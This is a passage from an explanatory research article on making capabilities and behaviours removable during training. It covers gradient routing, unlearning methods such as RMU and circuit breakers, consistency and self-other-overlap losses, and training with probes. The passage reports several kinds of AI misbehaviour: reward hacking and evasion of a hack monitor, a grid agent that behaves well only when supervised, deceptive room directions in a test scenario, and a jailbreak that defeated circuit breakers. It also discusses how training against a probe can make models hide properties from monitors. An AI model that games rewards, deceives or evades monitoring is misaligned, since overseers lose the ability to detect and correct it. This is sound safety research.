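They compared the result with a model trained on filtered data and with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of unwanted text. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained each model on 64 forest stories and measured how far the loss stayed above its original level.

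When every forest story had a label, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU after allowing for the general damage it had done to the model. When some forest stories had no label and every method treated them as ordinary stories, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of the capability than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. But it also made the model worse on the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

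This damage was severe in a larger experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on text about hazardous biology and by even more, 1.939, on general educational text. After they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and retrained it on two hazardous-biology examples, the loss was 0.182 above its original value on hazardous biology and only 0.032 above it on general text.

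The deletion was therefore selective only after repair. The model became worse at predicting more than the 20 routed words, because the loss still rose by 0.171 with those words left out. But the full increase of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct token about 17% less probability on average, so it is worse at virology than before but still knows a good deal about it.

Cloud and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to the choice of tokens and region and to the strength of the masks, which makes it hard to balance removing a capability against preserving general performance.

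### Absorption

It may seem strange that routing can beat filtering when labels are missing, since both methods use the same labels and both let the model train on the unlabelled forest stories. A toy calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that predicting forest stories takes a quantity that should equal 1, and that the model supplies it as $c + m$, where $c$ comes from the ordinary weights and $m$ from the added neurons. The loss is

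$$(c + m - 1)^2$$

and both start at zero. A labelled story updates only $m$. An unlabelled story updates both, and their gradients are equal. If half the forest stories have labels, $m$ grows twice as fast as $c$, and learning stops when they add up to 1, at $m = 2/3$ and $c = 1/3$. Deleting the added neurons leaves a third of the knowledge. Under filtering there are no added neurons, so the unlabelled half of the stories pushes $c$ all the way to 1.

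Routing does even better if the labelled stories come first. $m$ then reaches 1 before any unlabelled story arrives, so the error is already zero and $c$ never changes.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. In their account, routing a limited set of examples creates features that are useful for a broader task. Those features also help the model predict related, unrouted examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

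Absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. This is probably why DEMix, an older design in Cloud and colleagues' forest comparison, failed. DEMix gives each kind of data its own set of neurons and uses one set at a time, so unlabelled forest stories went through only the ordinary set. In the toy model, $c$ would then have to reach 1 by itself. As expected, deleting the forest set removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

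The labelled and unlabelled examples must also have something in common. If $m$ doesn't reduce the error on an unlabelled example, the ordinary weights can learn from that example freely.

### Masking weights instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues' version of the method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), fixes two weaknesses of the original. First, blocking the gradient at an activation distorts what earlier layers learn, as in the example with 2 and 6. Second, masking an ordinary neuron's activation protects only the weights that bring information in, not the weights that send the neuron's result onward. Text that should stay confined can therefore still change what the neuron sends to the rest of the network.

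SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for weights that should not change. In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons, and sorted the training text into three classes:

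| Training text | While the model predicts | While it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | The whole network is active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled English | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled text | The whole network is active | All weights change |

The embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, were an exception in this experiment and learned from both languages. The second class trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which should reduce the damage when those weights are deleted. This class can be small. Here it contained a quarter of the English stories, and the rest were included with the unlabelled text.

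Shilov and colleagues then moved more and more of the Spanish text into the unlabelled class, to imitate a classifier that misses some of it. At every level, SGTM left the model better at English and worse at Spanish than the original form of gradient routing did. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM also removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did. But it again left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

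*Leakage* measures how much Spanish got into the ordinary weights. It is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish as well as the model does after deletion, divided by the number of Spanish tokens that went unlabelled in training. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, and after deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, so leakage was 0.7%. For a filtered model, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

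Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the trend continued, large models could be trained with less accurate labels, but 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because many of its words never occur in English. Virology shares far more of its vocabulary and underlying ideas with the rest of medicine.

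The same model provides the most direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a copy trained with perfect labels, switched off all the masks and measured the size of the gradients each language produced in each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish produced larger gradients in the reserved weights and English in the others, as expected if absorption occurs. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the ordinary weights, which seems to imply more leakage than there was. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Because this model was trained with perfect labels, the test shows that reserved weights attract the right gradients once they have specialised, but not how they come to specialise when labels are missing.

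### How hard it is to relearn what was removed

Shilov and colleagues' second experiment used more realistic labels. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

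At any given level of performance on general subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final performance on the neighbouring subjects was between theirs. It apparently kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removes, while learning less of the biology that the weak filter lets through. The method slowed training on general subjects by about 6%.

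They then fine-tuned each model, as an adversary would, on half biology text and half other text until it was as good at biology as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |

RMU's model had evidently kept most of its knowledge of biology, whereas the SGTM model had to learn it almost from scratch. Some of the SGTM model's resistance to relearning may come from being a slightly worse model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the later part of its relearning looked like that of the weakly filtered model. So SGTM seems about as robust as filtering here.

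The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an adversary needed roughly two thirds as much to undo the removal completely. Deletion makes a subject harder to relearn but can't prevent relearning. It also can't stop somebody from pasting the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with filtering, and they recommend it as one layer of defence among several.

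### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. A laboratory working on vaccines needs knowledge of virology that a public chatbot could do without. A developer could train separate models on differently filtered data, but each would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) to get the same range of models from a single run.

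GRAM places several small modules beside the main MLP in every layer, one for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The main MLP is always on. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on too and always learns. In the main experiments, the rest of the network learned from such text only half the time. When the model trains on general text, a random module is on 20% of the time, which teaches the model to cope with or without the modules. After training, the developer sets $m_i$ to 0 for any subject a user should not have.

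Roland and colleagues measure performance against an ordinary model trained on everything. A *compute ratio* of 1 means that a model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model does at the end of its training, and 0.5 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through. The ratio for a removed subject rarely comes near zero. In a small test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.77 on the removed topics, close to the 0.78 scored by models trained without those topics. Both scores are high because predicting a story about aliens, for example, mostly requires knowledge of English and of how stories go.

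The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Across five combinations of subjects, GRAM came close to filtering in what it kept and removed, using a fifth of the training compute. Like the filtered models, it recovered little of the removed knowledge when an adversary fine-tuned it on 512 passages about each removed subject. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

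A simpler method did equally well using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. These adapters are removable because the underlying model never saw the restricted text. With complete labels, a developer may therefore not need gradient routing to build a removable module.

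GRAM had an advantage over LoRA when several modules were used together. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas combining four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything. One GRAM run can therefore supply sixteen combinations of subjects. GRAM also had an advantage when labelling was incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, and GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module on and every weight learning. On removed subjects it had a compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would produce this result, but they did not test the mechanism directly and list it among their open questions.

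GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects, perhaps because small models mostly learn general features of language while large ones also learn details that only the restricted text contains.

Larger models also recovered less of the capability under adversarial fine-tuning, but the test became easier to pass as models grew, because the adversary always had the same 512 passages while the amount of training data increased about a hundredfold. Roland and colleagues expect that an adversary with more resources would recover some of the capability even from a filtered model. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, was far above the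 trend, which they attribute to the settings.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues measured all of this by how well the models predict text. They did not put the models through the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a language model into an assistant. That training could weaken or strengthen the separation between modules. In their summary, they describe the work as preliminary and say it has not been used in Anthropic's production models. Anthropic employs two of them and supplied computing power for the scaling experiments.

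### Deleting a single article

Separate modules are practical for four subjects, or twenty, but not for millions of documents. But a publisher might ask a company to remove a single article, or a person might ask it to remove one page about them. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this with a design called NULLs. In each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 500 neurons were active for every article. Each of the roughly 6 million articles also switched on its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, chosen pseudo-randomly from its title. There are far more possible sets than articles, and two articles share only one or two of these neurons on average.

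NULLs trains without masking gradients or labelling facts as belonging to one article. Ghosal and colleagues think that interference between articles determines which neurons learn each fact. Every article updates the shared neurons, so what they learn about an obscure village soon suffers interference from other articles. The neurons assigned to the village's article suffer much less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. This resembles absorption, in that the part of the network that fits the data first leaves the other parts little to learn.

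To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article in place of the removed article's own. The model largely lost the facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much as a model retrained without the article did. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

A second test used the Harry Potter books. After removal, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them, while ten steps of fine-tuning undid one of the ordinary unlearning methods. The design did not appear to weaken the model, which averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

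However, the developer has to decide before training what counts as a source. If the model groups its neurons by article, a request to remove everything one author wrote may not match any group. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested models larger than 1 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the separation would survive further training.

### From subjects to behaviour

Text about virology or in Spanish is easy to recognise. Many safety problems, though, concern what a model is disposed to do, which is harder to label, especially if the model behaves well when somebody is watching.

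Cloud and colleagues built a very small version of this problem. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and they wanted it to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. They could check which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see in advance which squares they could check. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and to head for nearby ghosts when unsupervised.

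The routed agent had two sub-networks, one for each target. When the outcome was visible, training updated only the matching sub-network. Otherwise, it updated the whole network. The agent was then run on the diamond sub-network alone. With 5% of outcomes visible, it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many. The method works only if the agent still behaves coherently on one sub-network, which is not true of neural networks in general.

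In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tried the idea on language models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, and with 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. They targeted *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for instance by weakening the test its program has to pass. Their monitor caught some kinds of hack and always missed others. They added two sets of new neurons to the model. Attempts the monitor flagged updated only one set, and all other attempts updated both. After training, they deleted the set that the flagged attempts had updated.

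When Ward and colleagues instead used the monitor to penalise hacks, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped using the kind the monitor could detect and used another kind in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, the monitor never affected the reward, so evading it could not increase the reward. The model hacked freely during training, and deleting the reserved neurons then removed almost all hacking, including the kinds the monitor missed. The remaining model also solved the problems honestly about 16 percentage points more often than the starting model.

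This is the best evidence so far that routing can remove a behaviour as well as a body of knowledge, but absorption may not be the reason it worked. In the main experiment, the model had already found a hack that earned full reward, so it had little to gain from finding others, and undetectable hacks rarely appeared in training. That can't explain the results of some smaller experiments, where undetectable hacks appeared throughout. The reserved neurons may also have worked like an inoculation adapter, supplying the behaviour so that the other weights didn't have to learn it. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. When they measured gradients in small test environments, they didn't find the clear separation that Shilov and colleagues had seen.

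The method also failed in some cases. If the model finds only hacks, there is no honest work to reinforce. Honest attempts also update both sets of neurons, so deleting one set can remove some useful skill. If the hacks the monitor catches have too little in common with the ones it misses, the missed ones survive.

That last failure may matter most for a disposition such as deception, which none of these experiments tried to remove from a large language model. A developer can label only the lies that somebody caught, and those may be the clumsy ones. If skilful lies depend on different features, the ordinary weights would learn those features, and deleting the reserved neurons would not remove them.

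## What happens when the training loss is written on internal representations?

With a representation-based loss, the developer specifies what the activations should look like, whereas gradient routing only determines which weights learn from an example. The developer chooses one or more layers, writes a formula that scores the activations there, and trains the weights to lower the score. Researchers have used such losses to make models forget hazardous biology, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) and deceive less, and to make the facts that models invent easier to detect.

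### What the gradient contains

If $h$ stands for the activations and $\theta$ for the weights, the gradient of such a loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The factor on the right is the rate at which the loss changes with each component of the activations. The factor on the left translates these rates into changes to the weights. A reward does not provide these rates. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gave its loss a weight of only 0.0001, because even small gradients from a loss on activations can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

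A better score doesn't always mean better behaviour, though. Suppose that a model's tendency to insult people is $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two components of its activations, both starting at 0.5. A probe reads only $a$. If the developer trains the model to minimise $a^2$ and nothing else, $a$ falls to 0 and the tendency halves. But the rest of training may still favour insults, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contain them. The total loss might then be

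$$a^2+(a+b-1)^2$$

Training now ends at $a=0$ and $b=1$, where both terms are zero. The probe detects nothing, but the model is as insulting as before. Whether the behaviour changes therefore depends partly on what else the training rewards.

### Moving harmful representations

One family of losses pushes the activations for harmful content away from where they were. Its best-known early member is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), one of the unlearning methods in the previous section's comparisons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each token $t$, the loss is

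$$\underbrace{\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2}_{\text{hazardous text}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\|^2}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

averaged over the tokens of each kind of text. Here $h_\theta$ is the activation of the model in training, $h_0$ is that of the original model, $u$ is a random vector of length one that stays fixed, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The first term pushes every token of hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers then struggle to process. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Unlike in the insult example, nothing pulls the unwanted behaviour back, because the second term covers only ordinary text.

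Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, using biology papers and code repositories as the hazardous text and Wikipedia as the ordinary text. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25% on either set. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and the score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 7.10. Accuracy fell to a similar level on 122 biology questions that the researchers had held back as too sensitive to publish. But the model lost a lot of legitimate knowledge of virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

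This loss of nearby knowledge fits a later criticism in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which describes the perturbation as unstructured because it takes no account of which features the activations encode. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret, so a developer can't tell from them what the model has lost. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, in which the target becomes $\beta\,\|h_0\|\,u$, so its length depends on the size of the original activations. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still used both RMU and this variant as baselines.

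*Circuit breakers* apply the same idea to harmful answers in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that a fixed random target worked badly for this purpose, and that the training failed to converge. They instead minimise

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0,h_\theta)\big)$$

on harmful answers, where $\cos$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are $(3,4)$, moving them to $(-4,3)$ brings the loss from 1 to 0. A second term again holds the activations on harmless text in place, and its weight grows as training goes on. Models with safety training would normally refuse before writing anything harmful, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some of the training examples and left only the harmful answers.

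On Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The conversation score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00, but the over-refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection was strongest against categories of harm that resembled the training examples.

Zou and colleagues presented this as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but a retest the following month suggests that the ability was still there. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to one of the nine kinds of attack and succeeded every time, where Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate for Llama. The attacker in this test controls the numbers that enter the network, which somebody typing into a chatbot can't do, and Schwinn warns that the result may not carry over to more realistic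 conditions.

Zou and colleagues also tested monitoring the model without changing it. They trained probes on the same data and stopped the model's answer whenever a probe flagged it. At about the same rate of false alarms, and averaged over five tests on Llama, harmful compliance fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade the probes, so the comparison makes the probes look better than it would if they were. In these tests, monitoring still provided most of the benefit without altering the representations the probes read.

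### Removed or only harder to read

Training can bring the circuit-breaker loss to zero without removing any information from the activations. Suppose it turns every two-number activation $(x,y)$ into $(-y,x)$. Each new activation is at right angles to the old one, so the loss is zero. The old concept direction $(1,1)$ gave 7 for $(3,4)$, but gives −1 for the new activation $(-4,3)$. The direction $(-1,1)$ recovers the old reading of 7, and does the same for every other activation. The later layers may be unable to use the information in its new form, which would explain why the behaviour changes.

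RMU is more destructive at the layer where it acts. If the first term of its loss reached zero, all tokens of hazardous text would have identical activations there, and later layers could not distinguish them. The knowledge could still be in the weights, since RMU changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues themselves write that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

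If a probe fitted before this kind of training doesn't detect a property afterward, that is especially weak evidence that the property is absent. Reusing a probe relies on what *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) calls the preserved-representation assumption, which RMU and circuit breakers violate by design. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that even without such training, a probe moved from one model to another can fail while the property remains easy to read in the second model.

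Fitting a new probe is a better test. Li and colleagues trained new linear probes at every layer on half of their questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so RMU had not simply moved the answers to another easily readable direction. But training did not change the layers below the three it updated, so a probe's failure there shows only that the answer was never linearly readable that early in the network. A nonlinear probe might also succeed where a linear one fails. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, by contrast, refitted probes recovered high accuracy, so information about toxicity had survived training.

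Relearning tests whether knowledge remains in the weights. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the RMU model recovered its biology knowledge after training on far less text than the filtered models needed, so most of that knowledge had evidently remained. Li and colleagues' linear probes had found almost none of it in their own, larger models. Li and colleagues don't count further training as a threat, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply RMU as the last step before releasing the model to users. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't apply to a company that publishes its weights.

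Training that moves a representation can also create a new signal for an inspector to detect. When Zou and colleagues fed their trained Llama model the beginning of a harmful answer, its activations differed sharply from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, and the activation vectors often became much longer. Both changes appeared before the model had written a word. They suggest using a probe to detect this shift and stop the answer.

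### Making two inputs look alike

Other losses compare the activations for two related inputs and penalise the difference. The developer only needs to know that the model should treat the two inputs alike, not how it represents harm or honesty.

Irpan and colleagues' *activation consistency training* pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one. The wrapped prompt contains the same request plus something the model should ignore, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or the text of a jailbreak. The loss is the average over layers $\ell$ and tokens $t$ of

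$$\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\text{wrapped})-\mathrm{stop}\big(h_{0,t,\ell}(\text{clean})\big)\big\|^2$$

The target is the original model's activations on the clean prompt, and $\mathrm{stop}$ again blocks the gradient, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt. Comparing the prompts at every position made training go wrong, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the tokens the two prompts share at the end.

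Before training, they checked whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations on the prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer achieved only 65%, presumably because the suggestion could still influence the answer through the other layers. Training the model to produce the clean activations itself reached 64%, so it captured less than half of the gain from overwriting all the layers.

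Activation training worked about as well against sycophancy as training the model to give the same answer to both prompts (output training), without lowering its MMLU score. It was much weaker against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and 5.7% after output training. But activation training kept the model more helpful. It answered 88.3% of requests that look harmful but aren't, compared with 75.5% after output training. Using both losses gave almost the same result as output training alone. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they were wrong to expect activation training either to fail or to work much better than output training.

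On Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers more consistent but pushed the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Activation training brought the activations together but barely lowered the output loss. Representations can therefore still change when the loss doesn't include internals. With either method, a model that behaves badly on the clean prompt learns to behave badly on the wrapped one too, so Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts where the original behaviour was safe.

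*Self-other overlap* is a similar loss aimed at deception. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, in which some neuroscientists think that people partly represent others' experiences as they do their own. They gave a model pairs of prompts such as one in which it plans to steal an object and recommends a room to itself, and one in which a burglar called Bob has the plan and the model recommends a room to him. The loss is

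$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}}\big\|^2$$

where $A$ is the output of the attention step at one layer and $d$ is its number of components. The thought behind it is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it represents Bob as it does itself, it shouldn't mislead him.

In the test scenario, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Mistral-7B sent him to the wrong room 73.6% of the time before training and 17.3% afterwards. Telling Mistral to be honest had made almost no difference. The rate fell from 100% to 9.4% for a 27B-parameter model and from 100% to 2.7% for a 78B-parameter model. Mistral's conversation score didn't fall, but the 27B model's fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and the 78B model's fell from 8.96 to 8.5.

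A model could trivially minimize a loss like this by no longer distinguishing itself from others at all. Activation consistency training prevents a similar collapse by fixing its target, but this loss has no term that preserves useful distinctions. Carauleanu and colleagues therefore asked the models where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and the 27-billion-parameter model still answered correctly every time, and the largest model did so 95.2% of the time.

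The training prompts closely resemble the test, which makes it harder to tell how general the honesty is. A model could do well by learning to name the room with the valuable object whenever somebody asks. When the story changed to a treasure hunt, Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. The larger models stopped completely. That is more encouraging, but the treasure hunt offers much the same choice in a new setting.

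### Training a probe and a model together

A developer can also train the model to make a probe more accurate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this with a probe that detects invented names, dates and citations. Several models wrote long factual answers, and Claude, using web search, marked which details it could support. In a test with planted errors, this labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

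The probe turns each token's activations into a probability, $p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{probe}}=(1-\omega)\sum_i k_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for an invented detail and 0 otherwise. BCE is $-\log p$ when $y = 1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ when $y = 0$, so it is small when the probe is right. The weight $k_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled detail and 1 elsewhere. The second sum uses only the highest score within each detail $s$, since only part of a detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1.

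An ordinary probe learns only $w$ and $b$. Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter in the layers below it, so the same loss changed the activations. To limit side effects, they minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ either measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's (KL regularisation) or is the ordinary loss for predicting text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the changed model's answers to the original's.

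| What they trained | Detection (AUROC) | MMLU | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 0.854 | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Probe and adapter, no regularisation | 0.894 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| Probe and adapter, KL regularisation at $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.890 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

Joint training improved detection modestly, and with enough regularisation it had almost no downside. Detection is still unreliable. In long answers, the best probes catch about 70% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones.

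Some jointly trained models also seemed to become more cautious, although nothing in the loss required it. One version of Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match, as the original had, but added that it couldn't confirm the name. The evidence is a set of selected examples, which Obeso and colleagues call anecdotal. They saw the effect only with the probe at the last layer and very light regularisation. Perhaps the last layer matters because its activations directly determine the next word, so a change that makes an error detectable by the probe can also change what the model writes. Light regularisation also harmed the model's general performance. With the probe slightly earlier in the smaller Llama, the same setting gave an MMLU score of 67.4%, and the judge preferred the changed model's answers only 34.4% of the time.

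It is also unclear how much these probes detect information private to the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model and its probe over another model's text, detection was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC worse than on its own text. The probe may mostly check facts against the knowledge of the model it runs on. That would help catch honest mistakes, but it isn't clear that it would reveal whether a model knew its statement was false.

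### Penalising an alarm or improving a signal

Joint training and a penalty on a probe's score both send gradients through the probe, but in different directions. Take the earlier activations $(3,4)$, with $w=(1,1)$ and $b=-5$, so that $z=2$ and $p$ is about 0.88. In joint training, the gradient with respect to the activations is

$$(p-y)\,w$$

The gradient is $-0.12\,w$ if the detail is invented, so training raises the score, and $0.88\,w$ if it is genuine, so training lowers it. The scores move apart, which makes the two cases easier to distinguish. With the penalty from the first section, $\max(0,1+z)$, the gradient is $w$ in both cases, so training lowers the score whether or not the detail is invented. The text and labels in Obeso and colleagues' data were also fixed in advance, so hiding an error from the probe could only increase the loss.

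Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* attributes the danger to a closed loop, in which a tool's reading shapes the gradient and the gradient changes the activations that the tool reads. Joint training has the same loop, but its gradient makes the reading more accurate on the labelled data. With an alarm penalty, the model can lower the loss either by improving its behaviour or by changing its activations so that the tool no longer detects the bad behaviour, as in the insult example.

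If the developer kept the probe frozen in that example, a new probe could read $b$ and detect the insults. Nanda expects real models to behave similarly. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he worries more about refitting the probe regularly, say every 100 steps. The refitted probe would find $b$, training would push that down too, and the model might eventually represent the tendency in a way that no such probe can read. For instance, a component could be 0 when the model is polite, and +1 or −1 equally often when it is insulting. The average is 0 in both cases, and a linear probe does no better than chance, but squaring the component separates the two cases perfectly. Nanda adds that refitting would probably also make the training more effective. He presents all of this as intuition that needs testing.

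A commenter on Byrnes's essay is more optimistic about refitting. He proposes refitting the probe to the current activations at every step and backpropagating through the refitting, so that merely moving the representation would never lower the loss. He concedes that a model could still hide the property by encoding it nonlinearly, but doubts that training would often produce such an encoding, because the model would have to learn it from scratch and it is more complicated.

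Losses that make internal representations more alike should affect some probes more than others. After activation consistency training, a probe that detects signs of a jailbreak in the last tokens of a prompt should do worse, because the loss shrinks the difference the probe relies on. A probe for the underlying harmful request might do better, since the wrapped prompt's activations are now more like the clean prompt's. With self-other overlap, the probes most at risk are those that depend on the model representing its own goals differently from other people's, and a developer might want such a probe to detect deception.

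## What happens when a probe's score becomes part of the reward?

When a probe's score is part of the reward, the model learns which of its responses earned more, but not how to change the activations that the probe reads. Training therefore can't directly adjust those activations to fool the probe, but it can still reinforce responses that happen to fool it.

### The term that policy gradients leave out

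Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs. A response $y$ earns $R(y)$ for passing tests, minus a penalty if a probe detects cheating. The probe reads the model's own activations, so its score $s_\theta(y)$ depends on the weights as well as on the text. Training should maximise the average

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big[R(y)-\lambda\,s_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The weights appear twice, in the probability of each response and in its score, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, both are averages over the model's own responses:

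$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\lambda s_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The second changes the activations behind a given response, so it would train the model to lower the probe's score while still writing the same cheating program. Standard policy-gradient algorithms compute only the first term because they treat the reward as a fixed number. *The Obfuscation Atlas* makes the same observation. These algorithms therefore follow the wrong gradient for this objective, but the omission is useful here because it removes the second term's direct pressure to evade the probe.

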